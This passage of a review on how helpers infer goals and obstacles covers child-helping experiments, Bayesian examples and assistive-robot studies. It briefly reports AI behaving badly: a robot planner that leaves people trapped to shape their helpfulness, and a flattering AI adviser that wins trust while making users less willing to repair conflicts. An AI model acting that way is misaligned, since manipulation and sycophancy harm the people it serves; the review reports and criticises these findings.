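The cabinet scene was one of ten tasks, covering four kinds of failure, that Warneken and Tomasello gave to 24 children aged 18 months. Each child saw five tasks in which the adult needed help and control versions of the other five, in which he did something similar but didn't need help. In the marker task, for example, he either dropped the marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it or threw it on the floor deliberately.

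| Kind of failure | Task | The adult's problem | More help than in the control version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Marker | He drops a marker and can't reach it | Yes |
| | Clothespin | He drops a clothespin while hanging up towels | Yes |
| | Paper ball | He can't reach some of the balls he is collecting | Yes |
| | Cap | He can't reach his cap | No |
| Physical obstacle | Cabinet | The doors are closed and his hands are full | Yes |
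| | Chair | A bottle is on the seat he wants to sit on | No |
| Wrong result | Books | A book slips off the stack he is building | Yes |
| | Clips | He fails to put the last three clips on a board | No |
| Wrong means | Flap | He reaches for a spoon through a hole that is too small, unaware of a flap in the side of the box | Yes |
| | Rake | He reaches for blocks in a box, but getting them out takes a rake | No |

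Bridgers and Gweon suggest that the Clips task failed because its goal was too obvious. A row of clips with three left over looks unfinished, so children put the clips on the board in the control version too. The goal also seems obvious in the Rake, Chair and Cap tasks, but hardly any children helped.

Bridgers and Gweon attribute this to what the children knew about how to fix each problem. The children could try the flap and the cabinet doors before the test, but they had only watched someone else use the rake and had never cleared anything off the chair. The cap belonged to the adult, so they may also have been unsure whether they were allowed to touch it.

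Bridgers and Gweon rightly call these comparisons speculative. The tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the children's practice while keeping the task the same. The samples were also small, with 12 children in each version and one attempt each. If no children helped in the control version, at least five would have had to help in the other version for the difference to be statistically significant. The reported result for the Rake task (p = 0.22) is what three children helping, against none in the control version, would give.

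Practice also isn't enough. In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave the six successful tasks to 24 younger children, who helped reliably only when an object was out of reach. The children had opened the flap and the cabinet beforehand, but they didn't reliably open them for the adult. Some put a hand through the hole and felt around for the spoon, just as he had. They probably understood that he wanted the spoon, but not what was keeping him from getting it.

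Three young chimpanzees in the 2006 study also helped only with objects out of reach, even when the researchers added two tasks with more obvious problems. Reaching tasks may be easier because the helper only has to complete the movement the adult has begun, without working out what is wrong.

### A broken toy or the wrong button

Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017) tested means inference more directly in *How can I help?*. They kept the goal and the request the same and changed only the cause of the failure. Fifty-two children aged two to four first explored three identical-looking toys with an experimenter. Each toy had a yellow button on one side and a red button on the other. The yellow button played music on two toys but did nothing on the third, and none of the red buttons worked.

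A second adult, who had been out of the room, then came in and said that she loved music. She picked a toy, pressed the button on top twice and got no sound. She put her toy on one side of her and the tray with the other two toys on the other, and asked, "Can you help me play music?"

For half the children, the toys lay yellow side up, and a silent yellow button meant that her toy was broken and she needed another one. For the other half, the toys lay red side up, so she had pressed a button that never worked, and turning her toy over would probably help. When she had pressed yellow, 73% of the children went first to the toys on the tray, compared with 27% when she had pressed red. The rest of the children in the red group went to her toy.

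The children who went to the tray after she had pressed red also seem to have understood the problem, because they turned over one of the toys there. Turning over a new toy was as likely to produce music as turning over hers, since one toy in three was broken. But as Bridgers and colleagues point out, turning over her toy is more informative. If it plays, she pressed the wrong button, and if it stays silent, the toy is broken. Using a different toy changes both the toy and the button.

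The experiment can't rule out that the children wanted to hear the music themselves. They would still have needed to work out why the toy was silent, so the experiment is still evidence that they can diagnose a failure. They only needed to see that the adult didn't know how the toys worked, not that she had a false belief about the red button. The main limitation is that the children had learned about both possible causes a few minutes earlier, whereas most helpers have to think of the possible causes themselves.

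### Where an obstacle can lie

The Markov decision process suggests four places to look for an obstacle: the world, the recipient's abilities, the recipient's beliefs and the recipient's planning.

If the kettle is broken, the obstacle is in the world, and nobody can make tea with that kettle. A helper can infer this when everyone who tries fails, however they go about it. The helper should then act on the world, for example by repairing the kettle or heating water in a pan.

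If the woman can't lift a full kettle, the obstacle is her ability. In the model, the same action in the same state has different results for different people, so the transition function depends on who is acting. A helper can recognise this obstacle when other people can lift the full kettle, or when she can lift it half full but not full. The helper can then lift the kettle for her and leave the rest to her.

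If she thinks the tea is in the left-hand cupboard when it is in the right-hand one, the obstacle is a false belief. Her actions make sense given what she believes. To detect the false belief, the helper can look at what she has had a chance to see and how she behaves, such as whether she goes straight to the wrong cupboard and looks surprised. Telling her where the tea is should be enough. The man with the spoon instead lacked a belief, because he didn't know about the flap.

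She may also have all the facts and abilities she needs but plan badly. Suppose that every morning she puts the kettle on two minutes before her bus leaves, and she never gets to drink the tea. The evidence would be that she repeatedly makes a choice that is poor by her own standards, while knowing the facts. More information won't help, but advice at the moment of choice might. This obstacle is the hardest to establish because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, a helper who sees only her behaviour can always suppose that she wants something else, such as to hear the kettle.

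Some problems fit more than one of these descriptions. The man at the cabinet is stuck because the doors are closed and he has no free hand. The helper can remove whichever obstacle is easier, without deciding which is the real one. The choice matters more when the problem will recur. A child who hands over a working toy fixes the immediate failure, but explaining the buttons would also prevent the next one.

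### Telling two obstacles apart

Bridgers and colleagues give the example of a traveller struggling with a ticket machine. Suppose the machine keeps rejecting her banknote, and a helper too far away to see the note considers three explanations: the machine is broken, she is inserting the note the wrong way round, or nothing is wrong and she has been unlucky. A broken machine rejects every note. A working machine rejects every note inserted the wrong way round and one in ten inserted correctly. The helper assumes that one traveller in five inserts the note the wrong way round. The table shows the helper's belief in each explanation, calculated using Bayes' rule and made-up starting probabilities.

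| What the helper has seen | Machine out of order | Note the wrong way round | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| One rejection | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Three rejections | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Three rejections, then the machine accepts another traveller's note | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three rejections, then it rejects another traveller's note | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
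| Three rejections, then she turns her note round and it rejects that too | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After repeated rejections, the helper is convinced that something is wrong but can't tell what. Either obstacle would cause a rejection every time, so a wrongly inserted note remains twice as likely as a faulty machine, however often she tries. To tell them apart, the helper needs an observation that is more likely with one obstacle than with the other.

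Seeing another traveller succeed would settle the matter. Seeing another traveller fail is weaker evidence, because that person may have made the same mistake. If the stuck traveller turns her own note round and fails again, that is stronger evidence, because only one thing has changed. Suggesting that she turn the note round is also the best immediate help, because it should get her a ticket about 60% of the time. Sending her to another machine would work only about 30% of the time if she kept inserting the note the same way.

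Infants seem to use similar evidence about their own failures. In an experiment by Gweon and Schulz that Bridgers and colleagues describe, 16-month-olds saw a toy either work for some people but not others, or work only some of the time no matter who tried it. When the toy then failed for them, infants who had seen it work only for certain people were more likely to hand it to their mothers, while those who had seen it fail unpredictably reached for a new toy.

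### How machines look for the obstacle

Researchers have built assistants that deal with some of these obstacles separately. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied limited ability in a simulated household, where a helper robot assists a simulated person with a disability. Six numbers describe the person's abilities: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The robot can't see these numbers or the person's goal, so it estimates both from the last few steps of the simulation, using a neural network trained on simulated episodes labeled with the correct abilities and goals.

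The robot earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals, but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone. In one example, the person carries a potato to the microwave but can't open its door. The robot opens the door and leaves the rest to the person. A version trained without the penalty also switches off the microwave.

The robot and the person completed 48% of tasks in rooms that were new to the robot, compared with 59% for a planner that knew the person's true goal. The ability estimates made a fairly small difference. Before the researchers introduced the penalty, the success rate was 42% with the estimates and 37% without, and the version without them took slightly fewer steps. Cao and colleagues also excluded every combination of task and abilities that the person could manage alone, where a good helper does nothing. The penalty is meant to represent people's discomfort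 at unneeded help, but its size is a guess because no people took part.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot can correct false beliefs at the right moment. The robot watches a simulated home and keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. It does not act on a mismatch alone. In one example, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot does nothing until his mistake stops him from finding it. Then it brings him the apple from the refrigerator.

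The robot stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for help, and stayed out of 99.9% of those that didn't. The 99.9% means little by itself, because another model scored 100% by never acting. The robot completed only 14% of the tasks. GPT-5.4, which received the same observations without the table, stepped in at the right time in 11% of cases and completed 4% of the tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison is dated.

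When Zhang and colleagues removed the table of beliefs, their robot completed no tasks, which suggests that it needs an explicit record of what each person believes. But the table holds only beliefs about where objects are, so it can't represent a mistaken belief about how something works, such as which button plays music.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that mainly gives advice to people who plan badly. In its model, the person first thinks of an action, then makes a softmax choice between it and the assistant's suggestion, usually accepting a suggestion that seems clearly better and rejecting one that seems clearly worse. The assistant starts out unsure of the person's goal and biases, and learns about both from what the person does after each suggestion.

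In one test, simulated travellers chose which of 100 sights to visit in a day. About half of them had a bias that made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't allow for this bias could mistake such a refusal for a lack of interest in the sight. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether each traveller had the bias did significantly better than one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody did.

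In another test, simulated managers who overestimated or underestimated demand decided how much of three products to make. They scored an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched them before taking over scored 165.6, and one that took over knowing their true goals scored 187.6.

People can reject advice when the assistant has misunderstood them, but this protects them only if they can recognise bad advice. The simulated people also made decisions as the assistant's model assumed, with a kind of bias the model already included. This makes the problem much easier than the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved unsolvable. De Peuter and Kaski doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of how people decide.

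A person's mistaken beliefs about the world can also hide part of their goal from a helper. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre on the way. The tourist may want to do both, but doesn't mention them because they seem unavoidable. In that case, an assistant that sends the tourist by metro would follow the request but spoil the trip by leaving out the river crossing and the walk.

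The assistant of Tulli and colleagues starts with a set of ways the person might picture the world. For each one, it finds the bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal passes through, and treats them as things the person may want but hasn't mentioned. If one plan can include all the bottlenecks, the assistant needs no further information. Otherwise, it asks about individual bottlenecks, choosing them to keep the expected number of questions low.

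On four-by-four grids, the assistant needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every bottleneck. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types of environment, but saved none in the fourth. The larger grids also took more than five minutes of computation. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials for each setting and haven't yet tested the method on people. A real tourist may not always know whether walking through the centre was part of the plan or just incidental.

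### Failures with more than one explanation

Whether something is an obstacle depends partly on what would happen without it. If the closed doors are stopping the man from putting the magazines in the cabinet, he would put them there once the doors were open. The helper sees him only with the doors closed, so it needs a model of him and of the world to predict what he would do with them open. Simulations avoid much of this difficulty because the researchers put the obstacle there themselves. They can train a system on the true abilities, as Cao and colleagues did, or mark when help was needed, as Zhang and colleagues did. Obstacles in a real home are harder to label.

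The problem is harder when someone faces two obstacles at once. If the ticket machine is out of order and the traveller is also holding her note the wrong way round, fixing only one will not help. A helper who tries one fix at a time could wrongly rule out both obstacles. The helper would need to consider combinations of obstacles, and the number of combinations doubles with each possible obstacle added.

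The helper may also have to infer the goal and the obstacle from the same failure. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, set up such a case with two boxes. A man put a toy in one box. An experimenter and the child then moved it to the other box while he either watched or was out of the room. In both versions, he later tugged at the first box, now empty and locked.

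If he had watched the move, he presumably wanted the box open for some other reason, and 84% of the 18-month-olds went to that box. If he had been away, he presumably wanted the toy and was mistaken about where it was, and 72% went to the other box. The child therefore has to use the man's belief about where the toy is to work out both what he wants and what is wrong.

Suppose a helper starts out 80% sure that the man wants the toy and 20% sure that he wants the first box open. A man who wants the box open tugs at it with probability 0.5. A man who wants the toy tugs at it with probability 0.95 if he thinks the toy is inside, and 0.05 if he knows it has moved. After a tug, the helper should be 88% sure that he wants the toy if he was away during the move, but 29% sure if he watched it. A helper who thinks he was equally likely to have been away or watching should be 76% sure that he wants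 the toy and is mistaken about where it is.

The infants' behaviour fits this kind of reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Buttelmann and colleagues left out of the main analysis 18 children of this age who didn't help at all and ten who helped only with a parent's assistance. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

In real life, the helper often has many more possibilities to consider. If each of the 48 goals in Kumar and Steyvers's block game could go with any of ten obstacles, the helper would have 480 explanations to choose between. Many would predict the same few failures, so the helper's choice would depend heavily on which goals and obstacles it thought likely beforehand.

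## What do people weigh when they decide to help?

A helper who knows what someone wants and what is in the way still has to decide whether helping is worth the trouble. Researchers have often studied this decision with games in which people divide money with a stranger, where both the meaning of helping and its cost are obvious. In several newer experiments, people are busy with something else when a chance to help comes up.

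### Helping on a shared farm

Osborn Popp and Gureckis designed a video game, the Farm Task, in which players could help each other but the instructions never suggested it. They analysed 314 pairs of strangers who met online and played 12 rounds together. One player controlled a red farmer and the other a purple farmer. On each turn, a player could walk to a vegetable, carry vegetables to the barn or pass. A round ended once all the vegetables of both colours were in the barn.

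Each player began a round with 100 units of energy and used some with every step. A player's score, which determined a bonus of up to $5, was the number of vegetables of their own colour in the barn multiplied by the energy they had left. Picking up a vegetable of the partner's colour counted as helping, because it used energy and earned the helper nothing directly.

Suppose the red farmer, who will deliver six red vegetables, walks three extra steps, at one unit each, to fetch a purple one. She loses 18 points (three units times six vegetables). If this saves the purple farmer ten steps and he also delivers six vegetables, he gains 60. In actual play, helping in a round was associated with a loss of about 6 points for the helper, and receiving help with a gain of about 30.

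The table shows what made helping more or less likely. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of helping change when something increases by one unit. If a player would help on 20% of turns, an odds ratio of 0.45 lowers this to 10%, and one of 1.35 raises it to 25%. The influences are measured in different units, so a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a more important influence.

| What increased | What the model predicted | Odds ratio |
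|---|---|---|
| Distance to the partner's nearest vegetable | Helping on a turn | 0.45 |
| The player's remaining energy | Helping on a turn | 1.27 |
| The partner had just helped | Helping on a turn | 1.35 |
| The partner's total help so far | Helping on a turn | 1.26 |
| The player's carrying capacity | Helping at all in a round | 3.82 |
| The partner's vegetables at the start | Helping at all in a round | 4.66 |
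| The player's own vegetables at the start | Helping at all in a round | 0.22 |
| Patches contained only one colour | Helping at all in a round | 0.25 |

Each step took two units of energy in half of the conditions and one unit in the rest, and only some players could see their partner's score and energy. Neither difference had a detectable effect on how much people helped. Osborn Popp and Gureckis had predicted that both would matter, and they warn that their experiment may have been unable to detect an effect of the energy required per step.

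The utility-adoption formula may also explain why the effort required per step made so little difference. Doubling it doubles both the helper's effort and the effort she saves her partner, so the ratio between them stays the same. A longer detour increases only the helper's effort, which may be why distance mattered more.

Real players seemed to return favours, helping much more often when their partner had just helped. To check whether this was only because of where the vegetables were, Osborn Popp and Gureckis simulated pairs of players that always walked to the nearest vegetable, whatever its colour. These simulated players also "helped" whenever the nearest vegetable was their partner's, but they didn't do so more often when their partner had just helped.

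This excludes one simple rule, but the players may still have had reasons to help other than returning favours. Pairs tended to divide the farm by area, with each player clearing the nearby patch regardless of colour. Two players who divide it this way will keep picking up each other's vegetables, even if neither is repaying a favour.

Players also sometimes had a selfish reason to help. Passing used 5 units of energy, so a player with none of her own vegetables left could use less energy by walking to a purple one three steps away. She would still have to carry it to the barn, but doing so would bring the end of the round closer. The average loss to helpers suggests that saving energy wasn't the whole explanation.

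### One hundred everyday situations

The farmers could see exactly what they would give up by helping, but in daily life people have to judge for themselves what they would give up and how much good it would do. Qianying Wu and colleagues studied these judgements in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*. They wrote 100 short descriptions of people in need of help, such as a shopper who can't reach a can of tomato paste on the top shelf. Each of 215 participants read 50 of the descriptions and rated how likely they would be to help. Overall they were willing to help 72% of the time, but this varied from 22% to 99% between situations.

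Afterwards, 140 of the same people each rated possible motives in 20 situations. The motives included empathy, guilt, reputation, the hope of receiving help in future and the cost to themselves. A statistical analysis reduced 12 motives to two factors. One was the cost to the helper, and the other, which the researchers called the benefit to both people, combined the remaining 11.

Their model calculates the utility of helping, U, and converts it into a probability:

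U = −w × cost + (1 − w) × benefit + b

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU))

Cost and benefit range from 0 to 1. The weight w measures how much a person cares about cost relative to benefit, and b is a personal bias towards helping in any situation. As before, β is the softmax parameter.

Suppose β is 5, b is 0.1 and the benefit is 0.5. Someone with w = 0.4 would help with probability 0.86 if the cost were 0.1, and 0.55 if it were 0.9. For someone with w = 0.7, who cares more about cost, the probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.13.

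The researchers fitted the model to each person's decisions and tested it on decisions left out of the fitting. Across the 100 situations, the predicted share of people willing to help correlated with the actual share at 0.82. More complicated versions, such as one with a bonus for urgent situations, did no better.

Qianying Wu and colleagues also compared the model with one that gave cost and benefit separate weights. The single-weight model performed better, and they concluded that people who care more about cost care less about benefit, but this doesn't follow. Because β is free to vary, rescaling β, w and b can make the single-weight model match the other model's predictions, apart from limits on how large β can be. The model with separate weights therefore performed worse because it had an unnecessary parameter, whatever the relationship between people's concern for cost and for benefit.

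The study also can't show whether people help for the recipient's sake. The benefit factor combines the recipient's relief with the helper's good mood and reputation, and each rater judged all the motives together, which may have made the answers more alike. The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants had to assume that they could help and that the person expected help, and the question named a specific way to help. These conditions removed most of the uncertainty about goals and obstacles, but participants still raised some of it in their comments. Of the 118 comments that mentioned further considerations, 112 explained a reluctance to help, for example because helping might make things worse or because the participant might not be able to do it.

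### Interrupting a film to help

Helping also takes time that the helper could spend on something else. *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* (Vogel, Priestley and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in three experiments with 510 people. Participants watched a nature documentary while offers of 5, 10 or 20 credits appeared on screen, with varying chances of paying out. To accept an offer, they had to press a button rapidly or squeeze a handle for a few seconds. The film kept playing during this time, but it was hidden and muted, so they missed part of it.

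Participants earned credits for themselves in half of the blocks and for an anonymous stranger in the other half. They believed the stranger was real and would never know who had earned the credits, so they had no reason to expect a favour or a better reputation in return. In the first experiment, they still accepted 46% of the offers that benefited the stranger.

They also accepted the same offer more often in a "poor" block, where most offers were low, than in a "rich" block, where most were high. As offers became more valuable, the difference between the two kinds of block was greater for offers that helped the stranger than for offers that paid the participant. Foraging animals similarly accept poor food when better food is scarce and reject it when better food is common.

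In the model that fitted best, the value of accepting an offer is

value = r^α × p − o,

where r is the number of credits, p is the chance of receiving them, α allows for an aversion to risk, and o is the opportunity cost. The model needed a separate value of o for each combination of recipient and environment. The opportunity cost was higher when the stranger would benefit, and higher in rich blocks. It was slightly lower for helping the stranger among people who scored higher on empathy or agreed more strongly with utilitarian beliefs about everyone's well-being.

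It is less clear that adjusting to the environment made sense. Every block contained 36 offers, so accepting one didn't mean missing a later one, whereas a predator that catches one animal can lose the chance to catch another. Being selective made sense only for participants who wanted to limit how much of the film they missed or how much effort they made. Others may have compared each offer with recent ones.

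Vogel and colleagues also excluded people who accepted more than 90% of all offers, including 54 in the first experiment, so the results leave out some of the most willing helpers. "Poor" describes the offers, not the participants' incomes, so the experiments don't show whether people with less money are more generous.

### What children count as help

These adults responded to how much their help would achieve. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues asked whether young children also think of helping as making things better for the recipient, and whether they prefer help that achieves more.

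The first participants were 12-month-olds, who usually look longer at events they don't expect. The infants watched a cartoon helper repeatedly clear a short route for another character who wanted a strawberry. In one test, the helper then opened either a shorter or a longer route. In another, it moved either the obstacle in the character's way or one that blocked nothing. In each test, the infants looked at both events for about the same time. The evidence for no difference was substantial in the second test but weak in the first.

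The infants seemed to understand what the recipient wanted. In a control experiment, they looked for an average of 17 seconds when the character made an unnecessary detour and 10 seconds when it went straight to the strawberry. They may have recognised the recipient's goal without yet understanding that the helper's actions served it.

The researchers then tested 64 three-year-olds by video call. The children met a green character who liked apples, and two rocks blocked its routes to them. Moving either rock would let the character reach an apple, but one opened a shorter route. With a single apple, children chose the more useful rock 59% of the time. With an apple behind each rock, they chose it 45% of the time. Neither result was clearly different from guessing.

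The same children then watched two other characters move rocks and said which one had helped. They correctly chose the one that shortened the green character's journey 61% of the time when the other moved an irrelevant rock, and 64% of the time when the other blocked the shorter route. Both results were above chance, though the first was only just above it. When one character had moved the irrelevant rock, about half of the children at first said both had helped.

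When the three-year-olds chose a rock themselves, both options helped and one helped more. Only one of the characters they judged had helped at all, so their judgements don't show that they can recognise the best way to help. They may think that any improvement counts as helping, in which case neither rock was a wrong answer.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues consider this explanation and several others. Children of this age may find it hard to compare two possible futures, or they may understand what a good helper would do but not do it themselves. They may also have imagined themselves on one side of the screen and moved the rock that seemed nearer. Whatever the reason, children seem to have some idea of helping as raising another's utility before they reliably look for the action that raises it most.

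### Returning favours to robots

People also return favours to machines. *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality* (Zahedi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online game in which 540 people collected tokens alongside a robot. In each round, either the person or the robot became trapped in a room, and the other could stop collecting tokens to free them. Nobody told or paid the participants to help.

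When the robot freed trapped people, the odds that people would free the robot were about ten times higher than when it left them trapped. An increase of this size would raise a 50% chance of helping to 91%. Flashing the room to show that the robot was trapped had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers apparently didn't assign people at random to a helpful or an unhelpful robot, which weakens the comparison. They added the versions with an unhelpful robot to data from an earlier experiment. Participants may also have learned how to help from the helpful robot. In a similar game, described below, the instructions didn't mention that players could become trapped or how to free them, so a robot that rescued someone also showed them how to do it. If the same was true here, some people may have left the robot trapped because they didn't know how to free it.

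Zahedi and colleagues used these data to build a POMDP in which the hidden state is how helpful the person currently is. This state has four levels. When the robot is trapped, it updates its belief about the level based on whether the person helps. The robot's actions also affect which level comes next. Each time someone needs help, the robot chooses whether to free the person or signal that it needs help itself. Its reward increases with the person's helpfulness and is reduced by a penalty for the action it takes.

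In a second experiment, 100 people played nine rounds with one of five robots. Teams with the planning robot collected about 13 more tokens per round than teams whose robot never helped or signalled, and about 5 more than teams whose robot helped only if the person had helped last time. But teams whose robot always helped and signalled did as well as teams with the planning robot. People helped the planning robot slightly more often than the one that always helped, though the difference was not significant.

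So the experiment supports generosity more than strategic planning. The planning model also lacks something essential to helping, because its reward includes nothing for getting the person out of the room. The robot frees people only to make them more helpful. In a simulation of two encounters, it usually left the person trapped in the first unless the designers had set a high reward for increasing helpfulness. Zahedi and colleagues recommend safeguards for such robots, including telling people that the robot adapts to them, letting them opt out and influencing them no more than necessary. A designer should also add the person's benefit to the reward, as utility adoption does.

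In *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) found that help from a robot could also lead people to help someone else later. They had 401 people play a similar game with a different partner in each round, either a robot or what appeared to be another person.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people in a conflict were less willing to repair it after advice from an AI system that flattered them or agreed with them too readily than after less flattering advice. Their willingness was 28% lower in an experiment with hypothetical conversations and 10% lower in one with live conversations. One possible reason is that the flattering system was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People still trusted that system more.

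Reputation seems to encourage helping less than direct favours do when machines are involved. People usually help those who are known for helping others. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human-bot and human-human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), however, people were less generous when they knew bots were present. They were less willing to help a bot, even one known for helping humans, and they gave less help to people who had helped bots than to people who had helped humans.

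### Which patterns should a machine copy?

All of these models are descriptive, meaning they predict what people do. A designer also needs a normative model, which specifies what a good helper would do. The two can differ because people make mistakes, and because a machine has a different role and gives up different things when it helps.

People are less likely to help when others are present, which is known as the bystander effect. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) describes a well-known model with five steps: a witness has to notice the event, realise that someone may need help, take responsibility, decide whether they are able to help, and choose to act. It also discusses prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. A machine that copied these tendencies might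 leave someone without help because of a remote chance of embarrassment. A machine should hold back when somebody else is likely to help, but not merely because other people are there.

Like people, a machine should weigh the burdens of helping, but it should use the burdens that apply in its own case. Software doesn't get tired, so most of the burden of its help falls on other people, such as a recipient who may have to stop working, check the result or undo a mistake. Machines also differ in what they give up by helping. A robot with one pair of arms can't cook for one person while it lifts another, but a program that can run many copies of itself gives up very little. Either machine should calculate what it would actually give up, and not become choosier just because its recent tasks were important.

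The farmers with bigger backpacks helped more, and a machine should likewise help more when it can do something much better than the recipient. It should also consider how well the recipient would manage alone, as parents do when they decide whether to take over from a child. The personal bias towards helping is less worth copying. In the model of Qianying Wu and colleagues, a person with a large b will often help even when the benefit is zero, so a machine with the same bias would keep interfering.

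A machine also shouldn't settle for any action that helps a little, which the three-year-olds may have done. If it can open either of two routes with the same effort, it should open the shorter one.

Reciprocity is harder to justify in a machine that exists to serve people. Someone who was rude yesterday may need help just as much today. According to Neuroscience News, people expect favours in return between equals such as friends, but their expectations change in unequal relationships. An assistant and its user aren't equals in this way. The second robot experiment also suggests that reciprocity is a poor fit, since the robot that based its help on the person's last action did worse than the planning robot, while the robot that always helped did not.

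Language models may still have picked up something like reciprocity. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared 22,500 prompts and responses from five models, all now old, in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved answer quality by up to 11%, but the effect varied between models and languages, and assertive prompts worked best in Spanish. Models could learn such a pattern from human conversations without anyone intending it, so a designer who wants them to treat users equally would have to test for it.

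The best argument for reciprocity is that it protects a helper from exploitation. Hu and colleagues cite research in which people took more advantage of a generous machine than of a generous person. But a designer can set explicit limits on misuse, which are easier to inspect than a general tendency to return favours. A machine can also learn from a favour without repaying it. For example, if one farmer fetches the other's vegetables, this suggests that the farmer who helped would welcome an arrangement in which each clears the nearest patch.

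Concern for reputation is also risky, because it rewards help that people notice and approve of, which may not be the help they need. The flattering advice gained people's trust but made them less willing to repair their conflicts.

An assistant still needs an accurate model of human habits, including the ones it shouldn't copy, because it has to predict what people will do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that assistants use structured models of human decision-making to infer what users want, but follow human standards of good assistance in their own behaviour. In the Farm Task, such an assistant would expect the red farmer to help more after receiving help, but would fetch her vegetables whether or not she had helped it.

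## When should a helper act, wait or ask?

A helper who is unsure what someone wants can act on its best guess, keep watching or ask. The right choice depends on how sure the helper is and what it would gain or lose from each option.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

Suppose that the helper in the kitchen thinks the woman wants either tea or a snack. Correct help is worth 4, wrong help costs 6 because she has to undo it, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability of the likelier goal, acting on that goal is worth

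4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6.

This is positive when p is above 0.6, so a helper that can't ask should act above 0.6 and wait below it.

Now suppose the helper can ask a question that reveals the goal but takes 1 off the value of helping. It can then give the right help, so asking is worth 4 − 1 = 3, whatever the helper believed beforehand. Acting at once is worth more than 3 only when p is above 0.9. When p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the helper should ask, even though acting would do more good than harm on average.

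*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the expected value of the helper's best action after an answer, minus the value of its best action now. An answer that couldn't change what the helper does therefore has no value. At p = 0.7, acting now is worth 1 and acting with full knowledge is worth 4, so the answer is worth 3, which justifies asking a question that lowers the payoff by 1. At p = 0.95, the answer is worth only 0.5.

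Asking is less worthwhile when it interrupts the person more or the answers are unreliable. If the answer is right 90% of the time and the helper follows it, asking is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 2, which lowers the threshold for acting without asking to 0.8.

| Question available | Value of asking | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6 |
| Costs 1, answer always right | 3 | 0.9 |
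| Costs 2, answer always right | 2 | 0.8 |
| Costs 3, answer always right | 1 | 0.7 |
| Costs 1, answer right 90% of the time | 2 | 0.8 |
| Costs 1, answer right 80% of the time | 1 | 0.7 |
| Costs 1, answer right 70% of the time | 0 | 0.6 |

Help can interrupt people too. If stepping in also reduces the value of acting by 1, that value becomes 10p − 7, and a helper that can't ask should wait until p is above 0.7. If a question would replace this interruption rather than add another, a helper that can ask should always do so. The same calculation applies to assistants that offer help unprompted.

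In these examples, asking is better than waiting unless the question is burdensome or the answer is unreliable. But if the helper can make tea and can't provide a snack, asking leads to useful help only if she wants tea. Asking is then worth 4p − 1, where p is now the probability that she wants tea. The helper should wait when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.83, and act when it is above 0.83.

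Waiting can also provide information. After the woman's first step towards the kettle, the helper is 73% sure that she wants tea, and acting on this is worth 1.3. If it watches one more step, there is a 61% chance that she goes left again, and acting would then be worth 2.8. Otherwise, the helper is back at 50% and should do nothing. Watching is therefore worth 0.61 × 2.8 = 1.7, which is better than acting at once unless the delay lowers the value of helping by more than about 0.4. This may partly explain why helpers in Kumar and Steyvers's block game passed on so many early turns.

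### Planning around a person's fixed behaviour

The kitchen example involves a single decision, but an assistant usually makes many during a task. In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. The person has one goal throughout and follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state of the world for every goal. The assistant treats this policy as given, although it may be poor.

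This assumption makes planning much simpler. If the assistant knew the goal, it could treat the person's response to each of its actions as part of the environment, so it would face an ordinary MDP. Because it doesn't know the goal, it faces one of several MDPs with the same states and has to work out which. After each of the person's actions, it updates its belief by the inverse-planning rule, then chooses its next action based on that belief. The model doesn't account for people who choose actions to show the assistant what they want.

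The assistant also has to learn the person's policy. Fern and colleagues' assistant initially assumes that the person follows a softmax policy. It treats this assumption as equivalent to a certain number of observations, then adds the person's real actions. It can therefore help immediately and later adapt to the person's habits, such as a preference for one of two equally short routes.

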